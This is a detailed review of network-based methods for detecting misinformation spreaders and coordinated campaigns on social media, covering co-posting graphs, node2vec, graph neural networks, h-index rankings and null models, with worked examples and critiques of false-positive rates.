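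CoCred therefore ranks websites as well as accounts, and Truong and colleagues suggest using it to assess new, unrated outlets. *Finding Fake News Websites in the Wild* (2024) uses a similar idea on Twitter. The method starts with a story that fact-checkers have debunked, finds the people who shared it, and looks at what else they shared. It worked best when it ranked sites by both their impact and their output, and the users it found were more likely than others to post fake news.

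### Co-posting similarity

Truong and colleagues build the co-posting graph by representing each account as a list with one number per website and joining accounts that have at least one site in common. Almost everybody links to the biggest news sites, so raw link counts would be misleading. The researchers therefore use TF-IDF, a weighting from text search that reduces the influence of common items. Its standard form multiplies an account's number of links to a site by the logarithm of (all accounts ÷ accounts that link to the site).

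Suppose 1,000 accounts are being compared, of which 800 link to a big newspaper and ten link to an obscure health site. A link to the newspaper then has a weight of ln(1,000 ÷ 800) = 0.22, and a link to the health site has a weight of ln(1,000 ÷ 10) = 4.61.

| Account | Newspaper links | Health links | TF-IDF list |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | (0.89, 4.61) |
| Q | 3 | 1 | (0.67, 4.61) |
| R | 5 | 0 | (1.12, 0) |

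The weight of a co-posting link is the cosine similarity of the two accounts' lists, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they share no sites. On the raw counts, P and R have a similarity of 0.97. With TF-IDF, their similarity falls to 0.19, while P and Q have a similarity of almost exactly 1. Researchers also use this kind of similarity to look for coordinated campaigns.

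### Embeddings and a vote

Node2vec is an algorithm that turns each account's position in a graph into an embedding, here a list of 128 numbers. It takes ten random walks from every account, each 80 accounts long, stepping from neighbour to neighbour. It then adjusts the embeddings so that accounts that often appear close together on these walks get similar lists. Two settings, p and q, control how readily a walk turns back and how far it wanders.

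The method uses no labels up to this point. To score an account, Truong and colleagues find the ten labelled accounts with the most similar embeddings and calculate the fraction that are low-credibility. If seven of the ten are, the score is 0.7.

Because of the vote, an account can get a high score without ever having reshared a labelled spreader. It is enough that the account reshares, or is a source for, the same kinds of accounts as labelled spreaders do.

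### Results

The researchers hid the labels of a random fifth of the accounts, scored them using the rest, and repeated this five times so that each account was in the test group once. These are the average AUCs:

| Method | Links used | Pandemic tweets | Midterm tweets | Midterm Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | Reshares | 0.91 | 0.89 | – |
| LoCred | Reshares | 0.77 | 0.77 | – |
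| Reputation Scaling | Reshares | 0.62 | 0.66 | – |
| TrustRank | Reshares | 0.53 | 0.52 | – |
| Personalized PageRank Trust | Reshares | 0.53 | 0.52 | – |
| PageRank Trust | Reshares | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| CoCred | Shared sites | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| node2vec | Co-posting | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Co-HITS | Shared sites | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| HITS | Shared sites | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

BGRM and BiRank scored between 0.50 and 0.61.

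Node2vec on reshares was the best method on both sets of tweets, which fits with the strong homophily in the reshare graphs (0.83 for the pandemic and 0.73 for the midterms). Homophily in the co-posting graphs was 0.5 for the pandemic tweets, 0.8 for the midterm tweets and 0.7 for Facebook. Node2vec on co-posting did worst on the pandemic tweets, where homophily was weakest.

That result was probably poor because the average account in the pandemic data linked to only 1.3 different websites, which leaves very little to compare. The average was 9.4 in the midterm tweets, and the Facebook data had, by the paper's count, 17.1 links between accounts and sites per node.

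LoCred and CoCred perform worse than the best embeddings but are easier to explain. A moderator can trace a LoCred score back to the reshares that produced it. The 128 numbers in an embedding have no individual meaning, although the moderator could look at the ten accounts that voted.

### Why distrust works better than trust

Truong and colleagues say the trust methods failed because people differ from websites. Good websites seldom link to spam, but credible people may well reshare unreliable accounts, because misleading content is designed to deceive and people have social reasons to share it.

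This can only be part of the explanation. Homophily in the reshare graphs was strong, so credible accounts mostly did reshare other credible accounts. I expect the bigger problem is that an account gains trust only when somebody reshares it, and most people on Twitter get few reshares or none.

On the five-account graph, trust settles at 0.215 for A, 0.199 for C, 0.196 for D, 0.182 for B and 0.170 for E. A ranks first despite being a known spreader, because both B and C reshare it. E has reshared only D, a credible account, but ranks last because nobody reshares E. The formula mostly measures popularity, which is a poor guide to credibility. *Friends as Sensors* found that the quality of the news people share on X hardly depends on how well connected they are.

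Starting from accounts with high-credibility labels does not solve this, because trust still cannot reach an unlabelled account that nobody reshares. Most accounts probably kept their starting value under both TrustRank and Personalized PageRank Trust, which may be why the two methods had identical AUCs to three decimal places on each set of tweets.

Distrust can reach any account that has reshared at least one other, so LoCred can tell many more accounts apart. But it misses unlabeled accounts that reshare nobody. A would be one of them without its label, and its distrust would be zero however much false news it posted. This is a serious gap, because Verdolotti and colleagues found that the accounts responsible for the most misinformation mainly belong to people whose original posts go viral.

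Trust-based ranking does work for finding fake accounts. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes methods that start random walks from known real accounts and rank the others by how likely a walk is to land on them. Few links join real accounts to fake ones, so the walks rarely reach the fakes. Friendships in such graphs usually run both ways, so a walk can still reach a genuine user who posts little. Spreaders are also harder to isolate than fake accounts, because many are real people with real friends.

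### How much of the result is built in

The co-posting graphs and the labels are both computed from the links that accounts post. Two accounts that link to the same sites in the same proportions have a similarity of 1 and equal average NewsGuard scores, so they must have the same label. Some of the homophily in the co-posting graphs therefore results from how the graphs and labels are computed.

CoCred is even closer to the labelling rule. Truong and colleagues label an account by the average NewsGuard score of its sites. CoCred estimates site scores from the labelled accounts, then scores each remaining account by the average for its sites. In effect, it reconstructs NewsGuard's list and applies it to those accounts. This would be most useful for sites that NewsGuard has not rated, but the test includes only accounts whose sites all have ratings.

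The reshare graph has a milder version of the same problem. Truong and colleagues define credible accounts as those that "share or reshare" high-credibility sources, so a reshared link seems to count toward the resharer's average. Suppose B's only activity is resharing five of A's posts, all linking to a site that scores 20. B's average is 20, and A's is probably low too. The graph then links two low-credibility accounts as a direct result of how the researchers calculated the labels.

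Truong and colleagues built both the graph and the account labels from the same posts, so the two overlap even though NewsGuard does not look at who shares a site. Their argument that NewsGuard's criteria are independent of their methods does not address this overlap.

The overlap does not guarantee a good result. Co-posting had an AUC of only 0.65 in the pandemic data, and the trust methods failed on the same reshare graph that gave node2vec 0.91. But the overlap makes the high AUCs weaker evidence that a detector could predict what somebody will share next. A fairer test would build the graph from one month of posts and take the labels from the next.

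The paper also reports F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.89 for node2vec on reshares, but the researchers got them by trying a thousand thresholds and keeping the one with the highest F1. A platform could not do this for accounts without labels, so its F1 would probably be lower. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUCs.

### Predicting later behavior

Verdolotti and colleagues ranked accounts using the earliest 80% of reshares in two sets of pandemic tweets, then checked the ranking against the latest 20%. One set covers 51,962 Italian-speaking users over about ten months, and the other covers 129,507 users in many languages over about a year. They counted a post as low-credibility if it linked to a site with a NewsGuard score of 39 or lower.

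Their best simple method builds on the h-index, a measure that scientists use for citations. An account has an h-index of 4 if four of its low-credibility posts have received at least four reshares each. One hugely popular post barely raises the score, so an account needs to attract reshares repeatedly. The researchers then average this over time, giving recent periods more weight:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × h-index in the latest period

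With α at 0.5, an account whose h-index was 6 in the first period and 2 in the second would score 4.

To test a ranking, the researchers removed the highest-ranked accounts from the later reshare graph one by one and measured how much low-credibility resharing disappeared. On the Italian data, the time-weighted h-index came close to the best possible order, especially for the top accounts. It did better than rankings based on the similarity between accounts' resharing. A machine-learning model that combined six measures did slightly better, scoring 0.904 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

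These results are good evidence that prolific spreaders keep spreading, but weaker evidence about accounts with no record. The h-index needs low-credibility posts that an account has already made, and the researchers left out people who appeared only in the last 20%. The main reason to use LoCred and node2vec is that they could score some of those people from their links, but Truong and colleagues' random split does not show how well.

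The removal test also assumes that nobody else changes their behavior. If a platform suspended a popular account, its followers might find another source of the same stories.

### Other platforms

Truong and colleagues suggest that their methods could run on Mastodon and Bluesky, but there is reason to expect weaker results elsewhere. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* built a co-posting graph of websites from 24,658 Telegram chats, linking two sites only if they appeared in the same chats more often than chance would predict, given each site's popularity and each chat's activity. Homophily in the graph was just 0.22.

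The researchers then predicted whether a site was unreliable, questionable or reliable from the average score of its neighbours. They were right 38% of the time, against 36% for random guessing. Calling every site "questionable" would have been right 45% of the time, since 549 of the 1,222 test sites were in that class. The result does not carry over directly to accounts, but it suggests that some of the similarity between websites in an unfiltered co-posting graph may come from popular sites appearing everywhere.

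These methods would be harder to use on Bluesky because there would be few known spreaders. Nogara and colleagues found that people there shared high-credibility sites 125 times as often as low-credibility ones on an average day. LoCred would have few accounts to spread distrust from, and a vote among ten neighbours would rarely include more than one or two spreaders unless spreaders clustered very tightly.

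### Judging people by whom they follow

Follow links show what someone chooses to read. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022) used them to estimate how much misinformation people see from politicians, celebrities, advocacy groups and media organizations.

The researchers began with 1,005 public figures and organizations that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had checked at least three times, and found Twitter accounts for 816 of them. They converted PolitiFact's six verdicts to numbers: 1 for True, 0.8 for Mostly True, 0.6 for Half True, 0.4 for Mostly False, 0.2 for False and 0 for Pants on Fire. The falsity score for each person or organization is one minus the average of these numbers. For example, a politician with two True verdicts, three Half True and five False averages 0.48, for a falsity score of 0.52.

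A user's exposure score is the average falsity score of the rated accounts they follow, with more weight for those that tweet more. Somebody who follows this politician and a senator with a falsity score of 0.30 would score 0.45 if the politician tweets twice as often as the senator:

(2 × 0.52 + 1 × 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.45

This calculation doesn't use anything the user has posted. A reporter who follows a dishonest politician to check their claims gets the same score as a devoted supporter with the same list of follows. The score also misses posts that reach the user through retweets or recommendations, and it doesn't measure whether the user reads or believes what they see.

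Mosleh and Rand tested the score on a random sample of 5,000 people who followed at least three of the rated figures. People with higher exposure scores shared links to lower-quality news sites. The correlation between exposure score and site quality was −0.73 when professional fact-checkers rated the sites, and −0.54 when a panel of ordinary Americans, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, rated them. Both are strong correlations for social data, though only 5% of the links people shared went to one of the 60 rated sites.

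Exposure also had a correlation of 0.75 with estimated conservative ideology, so the score is about as closely related to people's politics as to the quality of the news they share. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because the researchers also estimated ideology from the accounts people follow.

Among people with similar estimated politics, those who follow less truthful figures still share worse sources. When Mosleh and Rand put ideology and exposure to these figures in the same model, the coefficient for exposure barely changed, at −0.71, while the one for ideology shrank from −0.55 to −0.02.

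More extreme users on both sides had higher exposure, but the relationship was much stronger for conservatives (0.83) than for liberals (0.16). The original abstract wrongly reported no relationship among liberals, and Mosleh and Rand (2022) corrected this three weeks later in *Author Correction*.

The scores depend on which statements PolitiFact checks as well as on its verdicts. Mosleh and Rand acknowledge that a liberal bias at PolitiFact could explain some of the partisan difference. They find some reassurance in the correlation with the politically balanced panel's ratings. But that panel rated news sites, not politicians, so its ratings cannot rule out bias in the scores of particular figures.

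The researchers intended the score for research and urged users to consider ethics and privacy. They also released it publicly through free software and, according to MIT Sloan (2022), a web app.

Other researchers still use it. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, studied 98,685 English-language posts on X for which users had requested a Community Note. Posts by authors with higher exposure scores were more likely to receive a note. But the team could score only 10,492 of the 22,915 authors (46%), because the method only works for people who follow enough of the rated figures.

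## Do graph neural networks do better than simpler methods?

LoCred and node2vec use only links. They leave out account age, posting frequency and writing style, which platforms also have on file. A graph neural network uses both the links and this account information. It starts with a list of numbers describing each account, called features, and repeatedly combines each account's list with those of its neighbours. It learns from labelled accounts which combinations are typical of spreaders.

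A graph neural network is worth its added complexity only if it beats two simpler methods. One is an ordinary classifier that uses the same features without the links, and the other ranks accounts by how much misinformation they have already spread.

### One round of message passing

This example uses the six accounts A to F and their seven reshare links, ignoring link direction. The only feature is the share of an account's posts that mention vaccines. In each round, an account's number becomes the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. C is linked to A, B and D, so its number goes from 0.2 to (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.475.

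| Account | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| B | A, C | 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| C | A, B, D | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.469 |
| D | C, E, F | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.269 |
| E | D, F | 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| F | D, E | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

C and F start with the same number, so a classifier that looked at one account at a time could not tell them apart, but their numbers differ after one round. In the second round, the vaccine talk of A and B affects the number for D, which is two links away from both.

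If the averaging went on forever, all six accounts would end up at 0.375 and the number would be useless for telling them apart. Most of these networks therefore stop after two or three rounds.

A real network uses dozens or hundreds of features per account and multiplies them by a table of weights in every round. It then applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. During training, the network predicts the labels of known accounts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

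### Convolution, attention and sampling

Network designs differ mainly in how much weight each neighbour gets. A graph convolutional network uses a fixed formula. Write h(j) for the current list of account j and d(j) for its number of neighbours:

new(i) = ReLU(W × Σⱼ h(j) ÷ √[(d(i) + 1) × (d(j) + 1)] + b)

The sum covers account i itself and its neighbours, and training determines W and b. Without W and b, C's new number is 0.2 ÷ 4 + 0.9 ÷ √12 + 0.7 ÷ √12 + 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.537. The division reduces the influence of popular accounts, which is sensible because a link to a celebrity reveals little about a person. If A had 9,999 neighbours instead of two, its contribution to C would drop from 0.26 to 0.0045.

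A graph attention network learns the weights instead. A small trained function gives each pair of linked accounts a raw score, and the network converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share(i, j) = e^score(i, j) ÷ Σₖ e^score(i, k)

If C's scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, and C's new number is about 0.78, leaving out C's own number. The network can thus learn that some neighbours are more informative than others. It usually runs several sets of attention weights side by side and combines the results.

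GraphSAGE samples some of an account's neighbours, averages their lists of numbers, and combines the average with the account's own list. Sampling limits the computation when an account has a million followers. Training produces a rule for combining the lists, not an embedding for each account, so the rule also works on accounts that join later. Node2vec has no embedding for a new account until somebody reruns the random walks.

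### Adding time

To follow accounts over time, researchers build one graph per period and pass the results in order to a recurrent layer. The usual choice is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which keeps a running summary of each account:

new summary = (1 − z) × old summary + z × candidate

The candidate comes from the latest period, and z is a number between 0 and 1. If the old summary is 0.2, the candidate is 0.8 and z is 0.25, the new summary is 0.35. The time-weighted h-index of Verdolotti and colleagues uses the same formula with z fixed at one half. A GRU instead calculates a new z from the data each time, so it can learn to ignore a quiet month and react strongly to an election.

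Chen and Han (2025), in *Spreader Behavior Forecasting*, forecast a credit score that changes with an account's behavior, because they consider a permanent label too crude for deciding when to intervene.

### A high score on balanced data

Rath, Salecha and Srivastava (2020), in *Detecting Fake News Spreaders in Social Networks using Inductive Representation Learning*, were among the first to use a graph neural network to detect spreaders. For each of ten false stories that Alt News had debunked, they counted everyone who retweeted it as a spreader and collected those accounts, their followers and the accounts they followed.

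The researchers divided the network into communities and looked at the accounts on the boundary of each one, meaning those that follow someone outside it. If such an account passes a story on, the story enters a close-knit group. They gave every account two trust scores, one for how readily it trusts others and one for how much others trust it. Their version of GraphSAGE then sampled each account's neighbours in proportion to the trust between the account and the neighbour.

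It classified 93.7% of boundary accounts correctly. GraphSAGE with random sampling reached 87.0%, graph convolution 83.9%, and LINE, an embedding method that uses only the links, 70.9%. A threshold on the trust scores reached 62.2%.

Only 2,152 of the 217,373 boundary accounts were spreaders, about 1%. Rath and colleagues discarded most of the others so that training and testing used equal numbers of spreaders and non-spreaders. Their recall of 0.965 and precision of 0.918 on the balanced data imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8.6% of non-spreaders. At these rates, it would flag about 2,080 spreaders and 18,500 other people among all the boundary accounts, so only about 10% of the people flagged would be spreaders.

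The researchers gathered links only for spreaders, so friendships between non-spreaders are missing from the data. Graph neural networks may also have done better because they could learn to recognise that gap. The gap cannot be very easy to detect, though, or the simple threshold would have done better than 62%.

### Reply links on Reddit

Sakketou and colleagues tested more directly what links add by running classifiers with and without a graph on the same 4,150 Reddit users in the FACTOID dataset. They linked users who replied to or mentioned each other in a thread, and linked everyone in a chain of replies to the person who started the thread. They trained a graph attention network and three classifiers that don't use the graph, which were a support vector machine, logistic regression and a random forest.

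The features came from users' posts. User2Vec learns a list of 200 numbers for each user. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each post into 768 numbers, which the researchers averaged over each user's posts. The psycholinguistic features estimate personality and count certain types of words, such as words for anger.

| Features | Best F1 without a graph | F1 with graph attention |
|---|---|---|
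| User2Vec | 61.3% (random forest) | 61.6% |
| Sentence-BERT | 58.6% (logistic regression) | 61.2% |
| Psycholinguistic | 58.3% (logistic regression) | 53.6% |
| Random numbers | – | 47.8% |

With the best features, the graph adds 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance with 4,150 users. It adds 2.6 points with Sentence-BERT but lowers the score by 4.7 points with the psycholinguistic features.

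The last row shows how well the model does with reply links alone, since random numbers contain no information about users. If these are macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 for spreaders and the F1 for everybody else), as in the team's later paper, then labeling every user reliable would score about 42.5%, and guessing at random in the true proportions of spreaders and non-spreaders would score about 50%. The 47.8% result is weak support for the paper's conclusion that social interactions alone can indicate misinformation spreading.

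Reply links may be poor evidence because many replies are arguments, but they are not quite random. Plepi and colleagues found that in every month, links between misinformation spreaders and real news spreaders were rarer, relative to the number of possible pairs, than links within either group.

### Monthly graphs

Plepi and colleagues split the same Reddit data into 16 months and made two graphs for each. One links users through replies and mentions, and the other links users who posted similar content that month, whether or not they ever interacted. A graph neural network processes each month, a GRU connects the months, and an attention layer weights the months by importance.

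They tested the system in three ways: on the same users in later months, on users it had not seen in training, and on unseen users in later months. These are the macro F1 scores, each the best of several variants:

| Test | No graph | Replies, all months merged | Replies, month by month | Similar posts, month by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same users, later | 61.3% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
| Unseen users | 60.6% | 59.4% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
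| Unseen users, later | 60.3% | 56.5% | 63.2% | 64.2% |

The monthly graphs outperform the best classifier without a graph by three to six points. The paper reports average gains of about 10% to 15%, but those averages include much weaker baselines, some of which score no better than labeling everyone reliable.

Merging all the replies into a single graph gives worse results than using no graph in two of the three tests, so the gain depends on the order of events. The experiments test the model without its time component and then without its attention layer, but never without the links. A GRU that read each user's posts month by month, without any graph, might do just as well.

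The team also used a Twitter dataset of 3,541 users who hardly interacted with each other, so it could build only the graphs of similar posts. The graph networks reached 73.9% on unseen users, against 66.6% for the best classifier without a graph. On the same users in later months, the scores were 78.2% and 77.3%. These improvements cannot come from social ties, because the data contain practically none.

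Better descriptions of individual users may also improve detection. *Harnessing Personalization Methods to Identify and Predict Unreliable Information Spreader Behavior* (2024) compared User2Vec with an embedding trained directly on the detection task and one taken from a program that identifies a text's author. Its approach substantially improved on earlier systems.

### Links that record agreement

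The strongest evidence for using links comes from a system that accounts for which side people take on a claim. *Stand for Something or Fall for Everything* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 21 million tweets about 13,000 fact-checked claims to predict who would spread particular false claims. Its graph neural network passes messages along four separate paths. Two run through the people a user follows, one for supporters of a claim and one for opponents. The other two do the same for people who have shared the same posts as the user.

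The graph neural network that included people's stances had an AUC 32.65% higher than traditional benchmarks, which used text, network measures or both. Its AUC was about 5% higher than that of graph neural networks without stance. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a graph neural network, and a smaller part from including people's stances.

The network gave more weight to neighbours who opposed a claim than to those who supported it. Chen and colleagues interpret this as social correction, in which people are less likely to share a falsehood after somebody they follow refutes it. That is plausible, but attention weights only show which inputs the model relies on, and people who follow debunkers may already have been less inclined to share the claim.

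### CounterSpread, SMSD and other hybrids

Recent detectors combine links with many other kinds of data. *Following the Trail of Fake News Spreaders in Social Media* (Tommasel, Rodriguez and Menczer, 2022) combined the content of posts, user features, interactions, and the tree of replies and retweets that follows a post. CounterSpread (2025) uses similar data and applies graph convolution to the social interactions. *Identifying Misinformation Spreaders through Multi-Source User Modeling* (Chervinskyy and Tommasel, 2026) used graphs of similarity between users, interactions between users, and interactions with content. Combining these graphs with features from users' posts improved detection on a benchmark dataset.

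SMSD, the detector of Siddique and colleagues, has three branches:

- The user branch takes 130 numbers about an account's profile and writing style, 16 about its activity, such as how often it posts, and 8 about irregular timing, such as bursts, pauses and signs of automation.
- The network branch takes the accounts within three links of the user, where a link is a retweet, reply or mention. It describes each account with 18 numbers and runs three rounds of graph convolution.
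- The conversation branch takes up to ten discussions that the user joined. The language model BERT turns each tweet into 768 numbers, graph convolution passes these along the replies and retweets, and a GRU reads the discussions in order.

The branches produce lists of 144, 32 and 100 numbers. SMSD joins them into one list of 276, passes it through two ordinary neural network layers, and flags the account if the resulting probability is above 0.5.

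The main test trains on the people who entered the FibVID data earliest and scores those who arrived last. These are the results under CounterSpread's own labelling rule:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterSpread, original features | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| CounterSpread, with activity and timing | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SMSD, original features | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
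| SMSD, with activity and timing | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

SMSD is clearly the better detector, but the comparison does not show that its use of network links is the reason. The network branch supplies only 32 of the 276 numbers, and none of these tests runs SMSD without that branch.

Siddique and colleagues also used the stance-based labels to test a later GraphSAGE detector from Rath's group and IHFS, which is based on XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. GraphSAGE had a lower F1 than IHFS (0.45 against 0.50) but a higher AUC (0.75 against 0.72), so a graph network alone gave no consistent advantage over decision trees. SMSD had an F1 of 0.76 and an AUC of 0.86, probably in large part because its conversation branch processes the text of the tweets.

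### Catching spreaders early

SMSD's lead looks largest before spreaders have a long record, which is when a platform would like to find them. Siddique and colleagues sorted the tweets by time into ten slots and rebuilt every feature from the tweets posted up to the end of each slot. The table shows recall in six of the slots, again under CounterSpread's labelling rule.

| Slot | CounterSpread | SMSD, original features | SMSD, with activity and timing |
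|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 27% | 56% | 73% |
| 5 | 39% | 75% | 76% |
| 7 | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 10 | 86% | 87% | 90% |

The figures for the first slot, 0.4286 and 0.2857, equal three sevenths and two sevenths to four decimal places. The slot may therefore contain only seven spreaders, of whom SMSD caught three and CounterSpread none, and a difference that small could be luck. The second slot is more convincing, since its figures of 4% and 70% match 1 and 19 out of 27.

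Much of the early gain comes from activity and timing features, which raise SMSD's recall from 40% to 70% in the second slot. These features do not depend on who a person is linked to.

The paper gives only recall for these slots, and a detector that flagged everybody would have a recall of 100%. Without the precision or the false positive rate, readers can't tell how many innocent newcomers SMSD flagged. SMSD's lead is also smaller under the stance-based labels, where it caught 62% of spreaders in the first slot and CounterSpread, using the same features, caught 53%.

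### Ranking accounts by what they have done

The simplest alternative to these networks is to rank accounts by retweet counts. DeVerna and colleagues did this for 47,012 accounts using two measures: the h-index of an account's low-credibility posts, and its influence, the total number of retweets those posts received. Removing the top ten accounts by h-index would have eliminated 34.6% of the retweets of low-credibility links over the next eight months. Removing the top ten by influence would have eliminated 34.3%, and removing the best possible ten, chosen with hindsight, would have eliminated 38.1%.

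Removing the ten accounts with the most followers eliminated almost no misinformation, and choosing accounts by how automated they looked did even worse.

The rankings identify people who cause a lot of misinformation to spread, even if most of what they share is other content. The median share of links that went to low-credibility sites was 6.6% among the still-active accounts with the highest h-index and 3.0% among those with the highest influence. Suspending these accounts would mainly remove content that isn't misinformation.

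Verdolotti and colleagues added measures for people who reshare but rarely write anything. The repost count is the number of low-credibility posts an account has reshared. The early reposter index rewards speed:

index = average of (reshares the post received − the account's position in line + 1)

An account that was third to reshare a post with 100 reshares gets 98 points, and one that was last to reshare a post with ten gets 1. An account that did both has an index of 49.5, the average of the two. The plain count predicted later resharing better than this index, which was based on the idea that early resharers start cascades.

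The combined model is a random forest that uses six measures and has no graph layers. On the Italian data, removing the ten accounts it ranked highest eliminated 45.8% of later low-credibility resharing. Removing the top ten by time-weighted h-index also eliminated 45.8%, and removing the top ten by ordinary h-index eliminated 40.4%. With less history available, the time-weighted index stayed stable, while a random forest retrained on each shorter history became erratic.

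For the ten highest-ranked accounts, the random forest relied mostly on time-weighted measures of how widely others had reshared their posts. For accounts ranked 100 to 1,000, the repost count mattered most, and similarity to other accounts' resharing became more useful.

None of these studies runs a graph neural network and an activity ranking on the same accounts, so we can't compare the two directly. The rankings do show how much a network could add. In the data of DeVerna and colleagues, about 13% of the later misinformation retweets went to accounts that had posted no misinformation in the first two months. In the Italian data, 2.9% of the later resharing was between two new accounts. The ability to score newcomers would help mainly with these small shares, at least over a few months. It could matter more during a sudden crisis, when new accounts can become prominent within days.

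### What the networks cost to run

Graph neural networks can make predictions as quickly as simpler methods. *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, 2026) compared older, lightweight graph networks with ordinary classifiers on seven datasets. On a set of about 45,000 English news articles, GraphSAGE, one of the graph networks, took 11 milliseconds to make its predictions, while a small neural network without a graph took 14 and a support vector machine took 205.

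On the same articles, GraphSAGE had an F1 of 96.8%, compared with 73.2% for the neural network without a graph and 67.9% for logistic regression. However, the ordinary classifiers' scores had standard deviations of about 30 points between runs, while GraphSAGE's was 0.2. Such a large spread suggests that something went wrong in some of the runs, and an average that includes failed runs is not a fair baseline.

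The study also classified texts, not accounts, and it linked texts that used similar words, so the links contain no information about who follows or reshares whom. Kuntur and colleagues do cite Xu and Sasahara's research on accounts, in which embeddings built from the websites people share outperformed embeddings based on text or retweets and required much less computation.

### From the test set to a platform

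SMSD's precision of 0.82, which looks good enough to use alongside its recall of 0.87, was measured on FibVID, where spreaders are very common because everyone tweeted about fact-checked claims. CounterSpread's rule labels about 35% of FibVID's users as spreaders. Siddique and colleagues do not give the share among the test users, so the calculation assumes it is also 35%.

The false positive rate follows from the other three numbers:

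false positive rate = recall × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × [spreaders ÷ non-spreaders]

= 0.87 × (0.18 ÷ 0.82) × (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 0.10

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts and 1% are spreaders. SMSD would catch 870 of the 1,000 spreaders and wrongly flag about 10,000 of the other 99,000 accounts. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be spreaders.

The result depends somewhat on the assumed share of spreaders among the test users. A 25% share gives a false positive rate of about 6% and a platform precision of about 12%, while a 45% share gives about 16% and 5%. With the stance-based labels, where spreaders are 24% of the dataset, SMSD's scores imply a platform precision of about 7%.

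The real false positive rate could be lower than 10%, because most people on a platform never discuss fact-checked claims and may be easier to rule out than the non-spreaders in FibVID. But for even half of the flagged accounts to be spreaders at the same recall, SMSD would have to wrongly flag no more than 870 of the 99,000 non-spreaders, a rate of just under 0.9%.

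## When is a group that posts alike a campaign, and when is it a movement?

The detectors described so far score one account at a time, but an account in an influence campaign may look ordinary by itself. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, therefore argue for looking at the group. They and others search for coordinated behavior, which is unusually similar or synchronized activity by a group of accounts and may or may not be deceptive.

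### From shared posts to clusters

According to Mannocci and colleagues, network methods for finding coordinated groups follow four steps:

1. Choose the accounts to examine, often the most active ones.
2. Link any two accounts that did the same thing, such as resharing the same post or using the same hashtag. As in a co-posting graph, the weight of a link is often the cosine similarity of the accounts' TF-IDF lists.
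3. Remove the weaker links.
4. Read off the clusters of accounts that are still joined.

Some methods also consider how many other people did the same thing, and how close together in time. Iannucci and colleagues start from a formula for links between co-authors of scientific papers. Each item that two accounts both shared adds 1 ÷ (number of accounts that shared it − 1) to the link between them, so each pair gains 0.5 if three accounts reshared a post, but only 0.001 if 1,001 accounts did. They then give a match less weight the further apart in time the two actions were, and give more weight to pairs that match repeatedly.

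### Where to cut

Suppose accounts V and W have a similarity of 0.97, X and Y 0.90, W and X 0.72, and Y and Z 0.55, while all other pairs among the five are below 0.3.

| Cut-off | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | V and W |
| 0.80 | V and W; X and Y |
| 0.70 | V, W, X and Y |
| 0.50 | All five accounts |

The similarities are the same in every row, and only the researcher's choice differs.

Many studies keep a fixed share of account pairs, such as the most similar 1%. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a 1% rule always keeps 4,995 of them, even if nobody is coordinating. The similarity needed to reach the top 1% can also differ widely between datasets. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), it was 0.48 in one case and 0.86 in another.

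*Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) tested 100 cut-offs between 0 and 1. At 0.4, most of the network stayed connected. Between 0.6 and 0.67, the bridges within and between the main clusters began to disappear. A cut-off based on statistical significance would have marked almost all the users as coordinated.

Researchers must also choose how much time to allow between two matching actions. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 known influence operations. Short windows found tightly synchronised accounts. Longer windows also found slower groups, but could link people who had independently reshared the same popular post.

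The review *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes raising the cut-off step by step and watching how long each group holds together. This gives a degree of coordination instead of a yes or no, which seems a more honest way to report the result.

### How much similarity would chance produce?

Two busy accounts can have very similar hashtag lists just because both use the popular hashtags. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much similarity to expect from that alone.

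They list every use of an item, with the account in one column and the hashtag, link or reshared post in another. Then they keep the account column fixed and shuffle the other one. Each account is still as active as before and each item as popular, but who used what is now random. (Doing this in full takes too much computing, so they approximate it by sampling.) For each pair of accounts, they compare the real similarity with 100,000 random ones:

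p = (1 + random similarities at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + 100,000)

If 499 of the random similarities are at least as high, p is about 0.005.

In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. That similarity was unlikely to arise by chance for the less active pair (p < 0.01), but not for the more active pair (p > 0.9). The median similarity expected by chance rises from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses each to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. A fixed cut-off of 0.7 would therefore flag many unconnected people simply because they post a lot.

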